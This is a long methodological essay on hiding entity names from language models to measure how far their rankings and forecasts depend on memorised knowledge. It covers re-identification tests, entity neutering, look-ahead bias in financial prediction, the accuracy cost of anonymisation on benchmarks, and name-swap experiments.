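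Zhu and colleagues conclude that tickers trigger more memory than dates do. The samples suggest this, but there are only 14 across the four conditions. The remark about valuation also shows the risk of relying on explanations alone, since a model can make unsupported claims about a company it hasn't recognised.

The design could support a stronger test, which would compare the ticker's effect when the date is visible (bright versus stock-blind) with its effect when the date is hidden (date-blind versus blinded). If the effect is larger when the date is visible, the model is probably remembering what happened to particular companies at particular times. One of the bright explanations shows this kind of memory by citing a chipmaker's jump to its daily price limit on 18 October.

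## When the model recognises the hidden entity

A model that recognises an entity from the rest of its row can use its memory in both conditions, which makes the name effect too small. Analysts can estimate how often this happens by asking the model to name the entities behind the codes.

### How the remaining data reveal identity

A single rare value can identify a gene, as with KRAS's 42% mutation frequency. A combination of ordinary values can too. If each of seven columns had ten distinguishable levels, there would be ten million possible rows for about 20,000 human genes, so many genes would have a unique row. But a unique row only helps a model identify the gene if the model remembers the values. A model would probably remember how often colorectal tumours have a KRAS mutation, which many papers mention, more readily than the gene's neighbour count in Cuccarese's table, which hardly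 any discuss.

Text often describes distinctive events. *Anonymity at Risk?* (2023) gives the example of a biography that masks its subject's name but says the person led the United States through its Civil War and was assassinated in 1865.

The clues can be much subtler. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) masked the names, numbers, places and dates in an earnings call, where executives present a company's results to investors. The remaining text mentioned design centres, production delays and a large order held up before shipment. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly identified the company as the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the period as the first quarter of 2018.

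A model can also recognise a biological sequence. Proteins are chains of amino acids, which scientists write as strings of letters. For *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave 22 language models the beginnings of 668 little-studied proteins and asked for the next amino acid. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on the real proteins and 9% of the time on shuffled copies. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35% and 8%. The GPT, Gemini and open-weight models did hardly better on the real proteins than on the shuffled ones.

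Tu didn't ask the models to name the proteins, so these figures are not re-identification rates. They do suggest that replacing a protein's name with a code may achieve little if its sequence stays in the prompt. For famous proteins, this also applies to other models besides Claude. Tu notes that most leading models can recite the sequence of GFP, a fluorescent protein that appears in many papers.

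### Asking the model to name the entity

In this test, the model receives the blinded prompt but must name the entity instead of producing a ranking. The test should run in its own session so that the model's guesses cannot influence its ranking. It should also use the same model as the ranking task, since a weaker one could fail to identify an entity that the ranking model would recognise from the same clues.

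The model can either name the entity freely or choose from a list. With free naming, the chance of a lucky guess is usually small, but it is higher for famous names. A model that answered "Apple" whenever it was unsure would get every Apple document right, so the analyst should also count how often it says "Apple" about other companies.

Giving the model a list of possible answers makes the guessing rate easier to calculate, though the rate may not be one divided by the number of options. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, tested decision models, which return probabilities for set answers instead of writing text. They masked 400 summaries of news about S&P 500 companies and asked each model to pick the right company from four in the same sector and size group. Random picks would be right 25% of the time. But the right company always had news, while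 a randomly chosen alternative might not, so a guess based only on news activity would be right 36% of the time. They reduced this to 28% by choosing alternatives with similar news activity. The commercial models scored 62% to 74%, and the open-weight model Laya scored 32%.

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o single masked headlines about companies in the largest size group, it named the right company 7.5% of the time. Picking at random from the group's 71 companies would score 1.4%, but always naming the company with the most headlines would score 7.0%.

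GPT-4o scored 6.9% on headlines from after its knowledge cutoff. The paper interprets this as little sign of recall, because random picking would score 7.1%. But that baseline rose only because the later sample had 14 companies in the group, and the model's score barely changed. A model can recognise a company from what it does, even if it has never seen the headline.

### Why the rates differ

The re-identification rates in these studies range from almost zero to 95%. Brilli and Georgila found rates near both extremes on the same kind of data. When they replaced gene names with random codes in their clinical test, the model recovered the exact gene in 2 of 72 attempts. When they replaced the names with descriptions of what the genes do, it succeeded in 114 of 120. The genetic statistics in the prompt seldom identified a gene, but a description of its function resembles the way papers introduce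 it.

Efe, Sapra and Ahmed (2026), in *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?*, masked the names of companies and people in 327 earnings calls. Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, still gave the exact ticker for 66% of them. None of the correct tickers appeared in the masked text.

| Hidden entity | What the model saw | What it had to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene | Genetic statistics with coded names | Name the gene | 3% |
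| Gene | The same, with descriptions of gene function | Name the gene | 95% |
| US company | Masked news | Pick from four companies | 62–74% (guessing: 28%) |
| US company | Earnings call without names | Give the exact ticker | 66% |
| US company | Opening of an earnings call without names, numbers, places or dates | Name the company | 31–66%, depending on company size |
| Chinese stock | Masked price data | Give the ticker | At most 3.0% |
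| Chinese stock | Masked price data | Give the ticker in five guesses, and the date to within seven trading days | At most 1.5% |

The last two rows come from the trading benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, and much of the difference is due to the type of data. News and earnings calls describe a company's business, which models have also learned about from many other texts. The benchmark's prompts contained only figures calculated from prices and trading volumes, and few texts mention a stock's volatility over a particular month.

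The 1.5% also comes from a stricter test, in which a model had to identify both the stock and the date. The masking is strong, but this joint rate overstates its strength. With five guesses at the ticker alone, the best model succeeded 10.2% of the time. Five random picks from 300 stocks would succeed 1.7% of the time, although clues such as the board a stock trades on make guessing easier.

Recognition also depends on how well known the entity is. GPT-4o identified 66% of the earnings calls from large companies, 41% from medium-sized ones and 31% from small ones. It identified every call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. For 93% of the Apple calls, it also gave the correct quarter and year, which it could not have done just by answering "Apple" out of habit.

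More text gives a model more clues to the hidden entity. A single headline was enough to identify 7.5% of companies in the group with a median value of $174 billion. With at least ten headlines from the same month, GPT-4o identified 38% of companies of similar size. Larger models also tend to recognise more entities. In the study by Efe and colleagues, under a looser rule that accepted part of the company's name, Qwen3.5-27B identified 75% of the calls and the 9-billion-parameter version identified 54%.

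### How much recall weakens without the name

Even when a model recognises an entity, it may recall less than it would if given the name. Maharjan and Liu (2026) measured this in *ShadowBench* with multiple-choice questions about technology, tennis players and actors. Each question describes an unnamed subject with one fact and asks which other fact belongs to the same subject. The wrong answers are facts about similar subjects, so gender or birth year alone does not reveal the answer. Maharjan and Liu then asked the same questions with the name included.

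For little-known actors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78% with the name and 62% without it, while GPT-5.4's score fell by almost 21 percentage points when the name was hidden. For famous actors, Claude scored over 98% with or without the name. Hiding a name may therefore do least to block memory of the entities that models know best. However, these descriptions were chosen to fit only one subject, and many rows in a table will identify their subjects less clearly.

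Models that reasoned step by step sometimes wrote down the hidden name and then answered as if the question had contained it. So when the reasoning text is available, searching it for real names is an easy extra check on a blinded ranking.

### Hiding more, and what it costs

For columns that reveal identity, Cuccarese suggests normalising the values, grouping them into bins or dropping the column. Each has a cost:

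- **Binning** hides an entity only among others in the same bin. If the top bin for mutation frequency in colorectal cancer is "over 20%", KRAS shares it with APC and TP53, which are also famous cancer genes. The model also loses the difference between 21% and 42%.
- **Normalising** hides the original scale but usually keeps the order, so the largest company in a sector may still stand out. Busch and colleagues also found that strong models could undo a simple rescaling of familiar values.
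- **Dropping a column** removes the clue completely, along with any evidence it contained.

The analyst can find which column reveals the most about the entity's identity by repeating the naming test, leaving out a different column each time. As with rescaling, any change must apply to both prompts.

With long texts, deleting more words may not stop a model from recognising the hidden entity. Efe and colleagues removed every capitalised word, number and year from the earnings calls, but Qwen3.5-27B still identified 63% of the calls under the looser rule, down from 75%.

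*Entity neutering*, a method by Engelberg and colleagues, rewrites the text as well. *Anonymization and Information Loss* describes a version with four steps:

1. A language model replaces names and other identifying details with placeholders.
2. A separate model tries to identify the company and the date.
3. If it succeeds with either, the first model paraphrases the text to remove recognisable wording.
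4. The separate model tries again. If it still succeeds, the process starts over with stricter masking.

The process stops after three rounds, even if the text is still identifiable. In the final test, GPT-4o mini named 9% of the companies, down from 67% with simple placeholders alone.

This protection also weakened the model's predictions. The researchers had GPT-4o mini read earnings calls from after its knowledge cutoff and score the risk of a credit-rating downgrade. When the model read the original text, a one-standard-deviation rise in the score went with a 6.1-point higher chance of a downgrade. The figure was 4.9 points with the neutered text and 4.7 points with simple placeholders, so the stronger protection did not weaken the predictions more than placeholders did.

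Results for neutering vary widely. A seminar abstract from the Universidad de Chile reports that, after neutering, models identified the companies in more than 500,000 news articles no more often than chance. Manela, who helped develop the method, describes an earlier test in which models could not recognise the company or the period in about 90% of one million articles. But GPT-4o's identification rates of 31% to 66% on earnings calls were also measured after neutering.

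Earnings calls are longer and more distinctive than most news articles, which may explain part of the gap. The 9% also came from earnings calls, so this doesn't explain it, but GPT-4o mini is a smaller model than GPT-4o and the samples differed. If a loop ends when one model fails to name the company, a stronger model may still name it. The final check should therefore use the model that will do the ranking.

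For a blinding test, the analyst should make the unblinded prompt by putting the real names back into the neutered text, so that the two prompts differ only in the names.

### How recognition shrinks the name effect

Suppose a model is 80% accurate with names and would be 60% accurate if it recognised nothing, so the true name effect is 20 points. If it recognises half of the blinded items and treats them exactly as if they had names, its blinded accuracy is 70%. The measured name effect is then only 10 points. In general, if the model recognises a share q of the items,

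measured name effect = (1 − q) × true name effect

The success rate in a naming test is higher than q because it includes lucky guesses. If the model names every entity it recognises and guesses the rest correctly at a rate g, its accuracy is a = q + (1 − q)g. Rearranging gives

q = (a − g) / (1 − g)

For the commercial models that Dehkordi and colleagues tested, g = 0.28. An accuracy of 62% gives q = 0.47, and 74% gives q = 0.64. The measured name effect would therefore be 53% of its true size at the lower accuracy and 36% at the higher, and the analyst would have to multiply it by 1.9 or 2.8 to correct it. The correction widens the margin of error by the same factor.

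The same calculation weakens one of the paper's arguments. Dehkordi and colleagues report that revealing the company names did not improve the predictions of a model called d1-ultra, as evidence that recognition wasn't driving them. But d1-ultra identified 74% of the companies while their names were hidden. If it recognised 64% of them without guessing, revealing the names would show only about a third of any benefit from recognition.

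For the gene codes, q is about 0.03, so the correction is negligible. For the functional descriptions, q is 0.95, so only 5% of the name effect would remain. Correcting for that would multiply every error by 20, so it would be better to change the blinding.

The formula depends on several assumptions that are unlikely to hold exactly:

- **The model either recognises an entity or guesses at the baseline rate.** If it can rule out two of four companies, it will guess correctly half the time without recognising the right one. This makes q too high.
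- **It recognises entities as often during the real task.** A list of four companies may prompt recognition that would not occur in a ranking, which also makes q too high.
- **It treats a recognised entity exactly like a named one.** *ShadowBench* suggests that it may recall less, in which case the name effect shrinks by less than the formula predicts.
- **The name effect is the same for recognised and unrecognised entities.** Famous entities are easier to recognise and may also have larger name effects. The formula then corrects too little.

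The last problem can leave the corrected estimate far too low. Suppose half of the entities are famous, with a name effect of 20 points, and the model recognises all of them. The other half are obscure, with an effect of 4 points, and it recognises none. The true average is 12 points, but the measured average is 2. Since q = 0.5, the correction doubles this to 4 points, a third of the true effect.

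The formula works for averages such as accuracy or a mean score. The excess change in top-k lists depends on squared differences, so the measured excess is roughly (1 − q)² of its true size, or about a quarter if the model recognises half of the entities.

### Why a failed guess does not rule out memory

A model can use its memory without being able to name the entity. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that a naming test gives only a lower limit on what a model knows, because a different prompt might draw out more. The model may also recognise something broader, such as the entity's industry. The researchers had GPT-4o reduce headlines to one sentence about their likely economic effect, and then masked those sentences. GPT-4o could name Nvidia from only 0.6% of the sentences about it, but it chose the right one of five industry groups for 62% of the sentences about consumer companies. A model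 that can tell a text is about a bank in 2008 can expect the bank's shares to fall without knowing its name.

A model may also link two facts directly, without recalling whom they describe. Maharjan and Liu trained models to forget certain subjects and then repeated the questions without names. For little-known subjects, the models still answered 60% to 90% correctly, though the hidden name never appeared in their reasoning. Some of those answers may have been good guesses, but the models could also have remembered such links. Tu's test is a similar case. It used proteins from families with no known function and at most three papers each, so there was little for a model to name, but Claude could still predict their sequences.

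Keeping only the entities that the model failed to name is therefore unreliable. It also removes many of the famous ones, for which the name effect may be largest.

A correct guess does not prove that memory affected the ranking. The model is asked to identify the hidden entity in the naming test, but it may never try to do so when ranking 100 genes.

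## What else is lost with the name

Suppose a company announces that it will lay off a tenth of its staff. At a failing retailer, this may mean that money is running out, while at a profitable technology firm it may just mean higher profits next year. A model given only the name "Company_12" can't distinguish the two cases, so hiding the real name can change its answer even if it has no memory of what happened after the announcement.

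Hiding the company's name also removes useful information. Some of this information is parametric memory, since the model knows that the company is a retailer only from training. But a human analyst would use the same background, which was available at the time of the announcement. An analyst could not have known then that the share price would later collapse, whereas the model may remember it. The name effect includes both kinds of knowledge and does not separate them.

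Finance researchers are well placed to separate them because they know when each outcome became public and can check whether a model could have read about it in training.

### Look-ahead bias and distraction

*Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) divides the influence of a company's name into two parts. *Look-ahead bias* occurs when the model remembers how the share price moved right after a piece of news. *Distraction* covers every other way the name changes the model's judgement. The paper's example is a neutral headline saying that Google will publish its third-quarter 2019 results the next day. A model that remembers the poor results may call the headline bad news, which is look-ahead bias, while one that remembers only that Google did well that year may call it good news, which is distraction.

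Researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 judge whether about 311,000 headlines were good or bad for the company's share price. They simulated a portfolio that bought shares after good news and bet against them after bad news, holding each position for up to a day. They then repeated the test with the company's name and main products replaced by "Blahblahblah".

One set of headlines came from the web and covered 6,723 companies, with a median value of $2.6 billion. The other came from the news agency Thomson Reuters and covered 678 companies from the S&P 500, with a median value of $57 billion. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021. The table shows the average daily returns in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point):

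| Headlines | Period | With names | Without names | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Before the cutoff | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters | Before the cutoff | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
| Web | After the cutoff | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters | After the cutoff | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

Before the cutoff, hiding the names raised returns in both sets. Glasserman and Lin assume that look-ahead bias can only help a strategy, so they conclude that distraction lowered returns by more than look-ahead bias raised them.

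The evidence for this is modest. Only one of the four differences is significant at the usual 5% level. After the cutoff, when look-ahead bias was impossible, the differences in the two sets had opposite signs. The paper's text also overstates the significant result as a gain of 4.37 basis points, which is the difference between the two standard deviations. The average returns differ by 3.10 basis points.

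One of Glasserman and Lin's examples shows how hard the two parts are to separate. A headline reported that Pfizer would buy Allergan for $160 billion. GPT-3.5 classified it as bad news for Allergan when the company's name was included and good news when it was removed. Allergan's shares rose 6% at once, but the deal collapsed six months later and they fell 15%. Glasserman and Lin suspect that the model remembered the collapse. If so, remembering the later outcome made its short-term forecast worse. Their definitions count this as distraction because the memory doesn't concern the immediate price movement, so distraction can include remembered outcomes as well as general background.

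They also suggest that names made the model overconfident. For web headlines before the cutoff, when only one version took a position and was wrong, the average loss was 242 basis points if the model had seen the name and 97 if it hadn't.

Another entry in the same table casts doubt on the figure of 97. It covers headlines that the model judged correctly with the name and wrongly without it. The named version gained 278 basis points on these, so the anonymised version, betting the opposite way, should have lost about as much, but the table lists a loss of only 4. The "wrong" group may therefore include headlines on which the anonymised version made no bet, which would make the average loss look too small.

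### Forecasting events after the cutoff

A more direct way to rule out remembered outcomes is to test a model only on events from after its training data ended. The downgrade test in *Anonymization and Information Loss* does this with 2,488 earnings calls held between November 2023 and December 2024. GPT-4o mini, whose knowledge cutoff is October 2023, estimated the chance that the rating agency S&P would downgrade each company within a year. Lopez-Lira and colleagues support this design, since they observed no recall of events after the cutoff in their tests. If hiding names still makes the forecasts worse, the model must have lost something other than remembered outcomes.

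The researchers describe the effect of anonymisation with a simple equation:

A = ρR + u

R is the score the model gives the original text and A is the score it gives the anonymised text, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between them is ρ, and u is the part of A that R doesn't account for. The first assumption is that u is unrelated to later downgrades, so that anything anonymisation adds to the score is noise.

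The anonymised score should then predict downgrades only ρ times as strongly as the original score, and its coefficient should be zero in a regression that includes both scores.

The results mostly fit. The anonymised scores were weaker predictors, at 4.7 points per standard deviation with simple placeholders and 4.9 with neutering, compared with 6.1 for the original. When the regression included both the original and the placeholder score, the original's coefficient was 7.3 points and the placeholder score's was −1.2, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

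The loss was larger than the first prediction implies. A correlation of 0.91 between the scores would put the anonymised figure at about 5.5 points. One possible reason is that the regressions compare companies in the same industry and quarter, and the two scores may agree less within those groups than they do overall.

The assumption fails for share prices. In a test on 7,352 calls, researchers compared the model's score for how positive each call was with the market's reaction. A one-standard-deviation rise in the score was associated with a return 2.49 percentage points higher when the model read the original text, and 2.33 points higher when it read the text with placeholders. When the regression included both scores, the placeholder score still had a clearly significant coefficient of 0.78, so it contained information that the original score lacked.

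Hiding the names may have removed some distraction. Or each score may be a noisy measure of the same text, so that two scores together are more accurate than one. An analyst could test this by scoring the original text twice. If the second score adds as much as the anonymised one did, distraction isn't needed to explain the improvement.

### Comparing the two sides of the cutoff

A *post-cutoff comparison* can also estimate how much of the name effect comes from remembered outcomes, by subtracting the name effect after the model's training cutoff from the name effect before it. The later effect reflects only lost meaning and other influences of the name, because the training data contains no outcomes from that period. The earlier effect may also include remembered outcomes, so the difference is an estimate of look-ahead bias.

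The researchers behind *Anonymization and Information Loss* added calls from the year before the cutoff and kept only companies with calls in both periods. The table shows how many points the chance of a downgrade rose with each standard deviation of the score:

| Text | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| Simple placeholders | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Neutered | 4.0 | 5.0 |

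With placeholders, the name effect was 1.8 points before the cutoff and 1.4 after it. Look-ahead bias would produce a difference in this direction, but 0.4 points is small, and each figure in the right-hand column has a margin of error of about two points.

The researchers focus on a related test of whether the original score predicted better before the cutoff than after. They model a contaminated score as S + γε, where S is the score without contamination, ε is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted from the text, and γ is how much of ε leaks into the score. If γ is above zero, the score should predict better before the cutoff. It predicted slightly worse before the cutoff, by 0.5 points.

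They conclude that there is little evidence of look-ahead bias in this task. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3.7 to +2.7 points, so memory could have strengthened the predictions by almost half. Many of the downgrades that followed the earlier calls also came after the cutoff, so the model could not have read about them. Shortening the forecast to three months reduces this problem and gives a similar result, but the margin of error is similarly wide relative to the effect.

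The test also assumes that, without memory, the scores would predict equally well in both periods. If downgrades were harder to predict in the earlier year, this could hide look-ahead bias. Something similar probably happened with share prices, where all three scores predicted significantly worse before the cutoff. Under the researchers' model, look-ahead bias can only improve predictions, so this result means that at least one assumption is false. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion from this test about look-ahead bias in share-price predictions.

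Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, found signs of look-ahead bias in two other tasks. Their recall probe gave Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model had to answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The combined probability of "up" and "down" measures how strongly the model commits to an answer. For the day after Kodak announced a $765 million government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. On average, the combined probability fell almost to zero right after the model's cutoff.

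The model's forecasts were better where this measure of recall was higher. When the model predicted share prices from headlines, a one-standard-deviation increase in recall strengthened the link between forecast and return by about 32%. When it forecast capital spending from earnings calls, the same increase strengthened the link between forecast and outcome by about 12%.

This test compares companies and dates within the same period, so it doesn't depend on the two periods being alike. But memorable days may also be days with unusually clear news, which would make headlines more predictive even if the model remembered nothing. Gao and colleagues report that the pattern was no longer statistically significant after the cutoff, as expected if look-ahead bias caused it. This is weak support, because recall after the cutoff was close to zero for almost every company, which left little variation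 to detect a pattern with.

The two studies used different models and outcomes, so their results are compatible. The press may cover a large share-price jump far more than a credit downgrade, which would give a model more chances to memorise it.

### Which details carry the meaning

An annual income of $10 million would be terrible for Apple and excellent for a company that had never made a profit. *Anonymization and Information Loss* uses this example to show how names and numbers depend on each other. Its anonymisation tools hide both, leaving only "FIRM_1's annual income is NUMBER_1".

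To find out which details matter most, the researchers kept one type at a time and replaced the rest with placeholders:

| What stayed visible | Average number per call | Rise in downgrade chance per standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | – | 6.1 points |
| Numbers and dates | 325 | 5.8 points |
| Companies, people and nationalities | 197 | 5.8 points |
| Products, events, laws and similar names | 18 | 5.1 points |
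| Places | 31 | 4.9 points |
| None of these | – | 4.7 points |

Keeping the numbers recovered 1.1 of the 1.4 points lost to full anonymisation, and keeping the names of companies and people recovered the same amount. Together these gains exceed the total loss, so they must overlap. For example, either a name or a revenue figure may be enough to tell how large a company is. These two types of detail are also by far the most common, so the results don't show that a single number matters more than a single place name.

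The row with visible numbers is the closest to epistemic blinding, which usually hides names but leaves the data in place. It suggests that blinding a table may lose less meaning than anonymising a whole document. But the figures are too uncertain to show that a 0.3-point difference is real, and some of the recovered accuracy could come from the model recognising the company by its numbers.

As with the drug class column, adding context to both prompts can restore some of the lost meaning. Last year's income, for instance, would show whether $10 million was good or bad. The naming test should come after any such addition.

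### Missing evidence and changed interpretation

Hiding names could weaken a forecast by leading the model to use different passages or to interpret the same passages differently. To tell which happened, the researchers had GPT-4o mini assess each call on the ten factors that S&P considers in its ratings, such as liquidity and competitive position. For each factor, the model gave a risk score and quoted the passage that best supported it.

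The number of factors with a supporting quote fell by only about 4% after anonymisation, but many of the quotes changed. For competitive position, the model chose the same passage in 34% of cases with placeholders and 30% with neutered text. Even when both versions had evidence for a factor, the scores tended to be higher after anonymisation, so the model was more pessimistic about companies it couldn't identify.

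The average of the ten scores also predicted downgrades less well after anonymisation. To divide the loss between the two causes, the researchers built two intermediate averages. One used the new passages but kept the original scores for passages quoted both before and after anonymisation. The other kept the original passages but used the new scores for the shared ones.

The size of each cause's effect can depend on which change comes first, so the method, called a *Shapley decomposition*, averages over both orders. Suppose that the original scores explain 10% of the variation in downgrades and the anonymised ones 8%. Changing only the passages lowers the figure to 9%, and changing only the interpretation lowers it to 8.5%. Then

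loss from changed passages = ½ × [(10 − 9) + (8.5 − 8)] = 0.75

loss from changed interpretation = ½ × [(10 − 8.5) + (9 − 8)] = 1.25

The two parts always add up to the total loss, here 2 percentage points.

In the real data, about 59% of the loss came from passages that the model still found and quoted but interpreted differently, as in the layoff example. The other 41% or so came from changes in which passages it found and quoted. The split was almost the same for placeholders and neutering.

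The split is uncertain because the total loss was only about 0.8 percentage points of explained variation, from 22.6% to 21.8%, so small changes in the data could shift the shares considerably. The method also counts two quotes as the same passage only if their wording is similar enough. Neutering paraphrases the text, so some matching passages may differ too much in wording and count as changed. A model might also pick a different quote if it read the original twice, so repeated runs on the original text would be needed to measure how often quotes change by chance.

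### The anonymization gap

Testing predictions against downgrades requires waiting for the outcomes. The researchers therefore propose a measure that needs only the two scores for each document:

gap = |A/ρ − R|

Dividing by ρ undoes the average weakening, and the gap is the disagreement that remains. Suppose ρ = 0.9 and a company's original score is 1, meaning one standard deviation above average. If its anonymised score is 0.9, the gap is zero, because the score weakened by exactly the expected amount. If its anonymised score is 0, the gap is 1.

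To link the gap to predictive power, the researchers add a third assumption, that the remaining disagreement is independent of the original score and equally likely to be positive or negative. If β is the predictive strength of the original score, the strength of the anonymised score among documents with gap g is

b(g) = β / [ρ(1 + g²)]

A gap of 1 therefore halves the predictive strength compared with a gap of zero. The measured effect was in the predicted direction. Increasing the gap by one standard deviation weakened the anonymised score's link to downgrades by about 37% for placeholders and 24% for neutering. The effect was also significant for calls after the cutoff, where removing remembered outcomes can't explain it.

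Comparing a model's scores with and without names could help in drug-target research, where outcomes may take years. An analyst could have the model score every gene both ways and examine the genes whose scores differ most. Running the same prompt twice would show how large a difference can arise by chance.

A large gap between the original and anonymised scores doesn't show which is better. The researchers model the original score as the standard and the disagreement as noise. If names distract the language model or bring back remembered outcomes, the anonymised score may be more trustworthy, and the formula no longer applies. An earlier version of the paper reports larger disagreements for smaller, less widely discussed companies and for texts with more uncertain language. Without data on outcomes, an analyst can't tell whether these disagreements reflect lost context or something else.

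### Why the two studies disagree

Glasserman and Lin found that hiding names improved trading results, while *Anonymization and Information Loss* reports that it weakened forecasts. The findings conflict much less for headlines after the cutoff, where Glasserman and Lin found no significant difference in either dataset. In the later study's test of 52,716 headlines, a one-standard-deviation rise in the score was associated with a return 0.439 percentage points higher when names were shown and 0.432 when they were hidden. Mullins, one of the developers of entity neutering, reports that original and neutered news articles gave the same sentiment more than 90% of the time and predicted returns about equally well.

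What remains is a contrast between a gain on headlines before the cutoff and a loss on earnings calls after it. Several differences between the studies could explain this:

- **What they hid.** Glasserman and Lin replaced only the company's name and products. The later study also hid numbers, dates, places and other people's names, so the model had less to work with.
- **The outcome.** Glasserman and Lin's portfolio bought shares only after the news was out, when the price might already have reacted. The later study's returns include that first reaction. Knowing the company may help a model understand the news without helping it find anything the market has missed.
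- **The measure.** For Thomson Reuters headlines before the cutoff, GPT-3.5 gave a verdict on 33% of headlines with names and 26% without. A portfolio holds only shares with a verdict, so a more selective model can earn more per share even if its scores contain less information overall.
- **The model.** GPT-3.5 is older than GPT-4o mini and may have been easier to distract.

Selectivity is probably only part of the explanation. Glasserman and Lin also ran a regression that includes neutral scores, and the anonymised scores for Thomson Reuters predicted returns 33% more strongly per point. A rough adjustment for the larger number of neutral scores reduces this advantage to about 17%.

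No study has varied these factors one at a time. A useful next test would run one current model on the same set of headlines from before and after the cutoff, hide only the names, and use both measures. For now, the safest conclusion is that a name can supply useful context and distract the model at the same time, and that which effect is stronger depends on the task. Results in chemistry were also mixed. Blinding made most predictions of one property worse but greatly improved one model's predictions of another.

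### Results on general benchmarks

The September 2026 study by Deußer and colleagues shows how widely the cost of hiding names varies outside finance. They tested five models on 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks, first in the original form and then with codes for names and other sensitive details. The table gives scores before and after anonymisation for three of the models on four of the benchmarks:

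| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | Answering from supplied documents | 0.80 → 0.32 | 0.69 → 0.34 | 0.82 → 0.38 |
| MMLU-PRO | Academic and professional knowledge | 0.63 → 0.55 | 0.47 → 0.42 | 0.71 → 0.61 |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.75 → 0.73 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.69 → 0.74 |

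The largest drop came on RGB, where the supplied documents are meant to provide the answer. This is more likely to have happened because the codes damaged the documents, or because the scoring program could not match the coded answers to the expected ones, than because GPT-4o mini depends heavily on memory in this task. Treating every name effect as reliance on memory would therefore probably overstate that reliance here.

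TruthfulQA was the only benchmark on which most models improved. The researchers suggest that names in its questions trigger false associations. They describe the scores as stable or better for all five models, but GPT-4o mini's fell slightly.

The tool removed the subject of some questions. In one about what happens in a solar eclipse, it replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with codes for places, and the model then chose the wrong answer. As in the earlier question about the euro, the tool had removed information the model needed.

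Scoring errors add to the uncertainty. In a question about a Mars rover, the model chose option D in both the original and anonymised versions. It got no credit on the original, where it wrote out the full answer, and full credit on the anonymised version, where it gave only the letter. Anonymisation therefore appeared to improve the result.

Deußer and colleagues also conclude that more capable models depend more on names. Qwen2.5-72B lost 6.9 points on average, compared with 2.3 for the weakest model, Teuken-7B. But Teuken averaged only 28% before anonymisation and scored zero on one benchmark, so its scores had much less room to fall. As a share of their original scores, Qwen lost about 10% and Teuken about 8%. More than half of Qwen's total loss came from a single benchmark, RGB.

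All five models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. They may handle codes better, but they have also learned more about the entities behind the names, so it is hard to predict whether hiding names would now reduce performance more or less.

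## Swapping names, or telling the model to ignore them

Replacing a name with a code makes a prompt look unusual, so some of the change in the answer may come from the code itself. A *name swap* avoids much of this problem. The analyst replaces the real name with another plausible name and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. The model still reads an ordinary text about a person or company, and only the identity changes:

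name effect = result with the real name − average result with the control names

The *control names* should usually be ones the model doesn't know, because a second famous name would bring its own associations. (The next section describes a clinical test that deliberately uses a false identity.) Using several control names also provides a noise floor, because differences between the answers for two unknown names can't come from facts the model remembers about either of them.

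### Early work on entity bias

*Entity bias* is a model's tendency to answer from what it associates with a name when the text supports a different answer. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" and asked whether Gates was a founder or a visitor in this context, and it answered "founder". Other researchers had already tried to reduce entity bias by replacing names with random ones of the same type.

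Wang and colleagues combined masking with swapping. They replaced each name with a placeholder and told the model that the placeholder could stand for any of several similar people, such as Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos or Steve Jobs. GPT-3.5 then answered "visitor".

They also tested the method on sentences that contradicted the model's memory of the entities in them. With the lists of similar names, GPT-3.5's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 71.8 out of 100. With bare placeholders, it gave no remembered answers, but its score fell to 37.9, probably because the placeholders gave no indication of what they stood for. The model relied on memory more when the two original names had the same position in their lists, apparently by matching them up.

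### An experiment with 995 famous names

Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, used name swaps to study annotation, in which a model labels a text. They chose 995 public figures with high Wikipedia traffic and wrote short texts about ordinary, invented people with the same names. They then swapped up to four control names into the same texts.

The texts came in four versions:

- **Explicit conflict:** the text contradicts the famous person's details, for example by describing "a 58-year-old plumber living in Winnipeg, Canada".
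- **Implicit conflict:** the text gives the same details indirectly, through a birth year or a description of the work.
- **Missing evidence:** the text leaves these details out and mentions only something like joining a choir.
- **Consistent:** the text gives details that match the famous person.

Wang and Song had three models label each person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender. They told the models to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, and otherwise to choose "cannot determine". All three models could draw on prior knowledge of most of the famous people. When given the names alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised 93% of them, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna each recognised about 99%.

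### When the text contradicts memory

No model gave a remembered label that contradicted the text, whether the conflict was explicit or implicit. With no such answers in 995 texts, the true rate for any one type of label is probably below 0.3%. Claude mislabelled about 6% of occupations in the implicit version, but its wrong answers didn't match the famous person's occupation.

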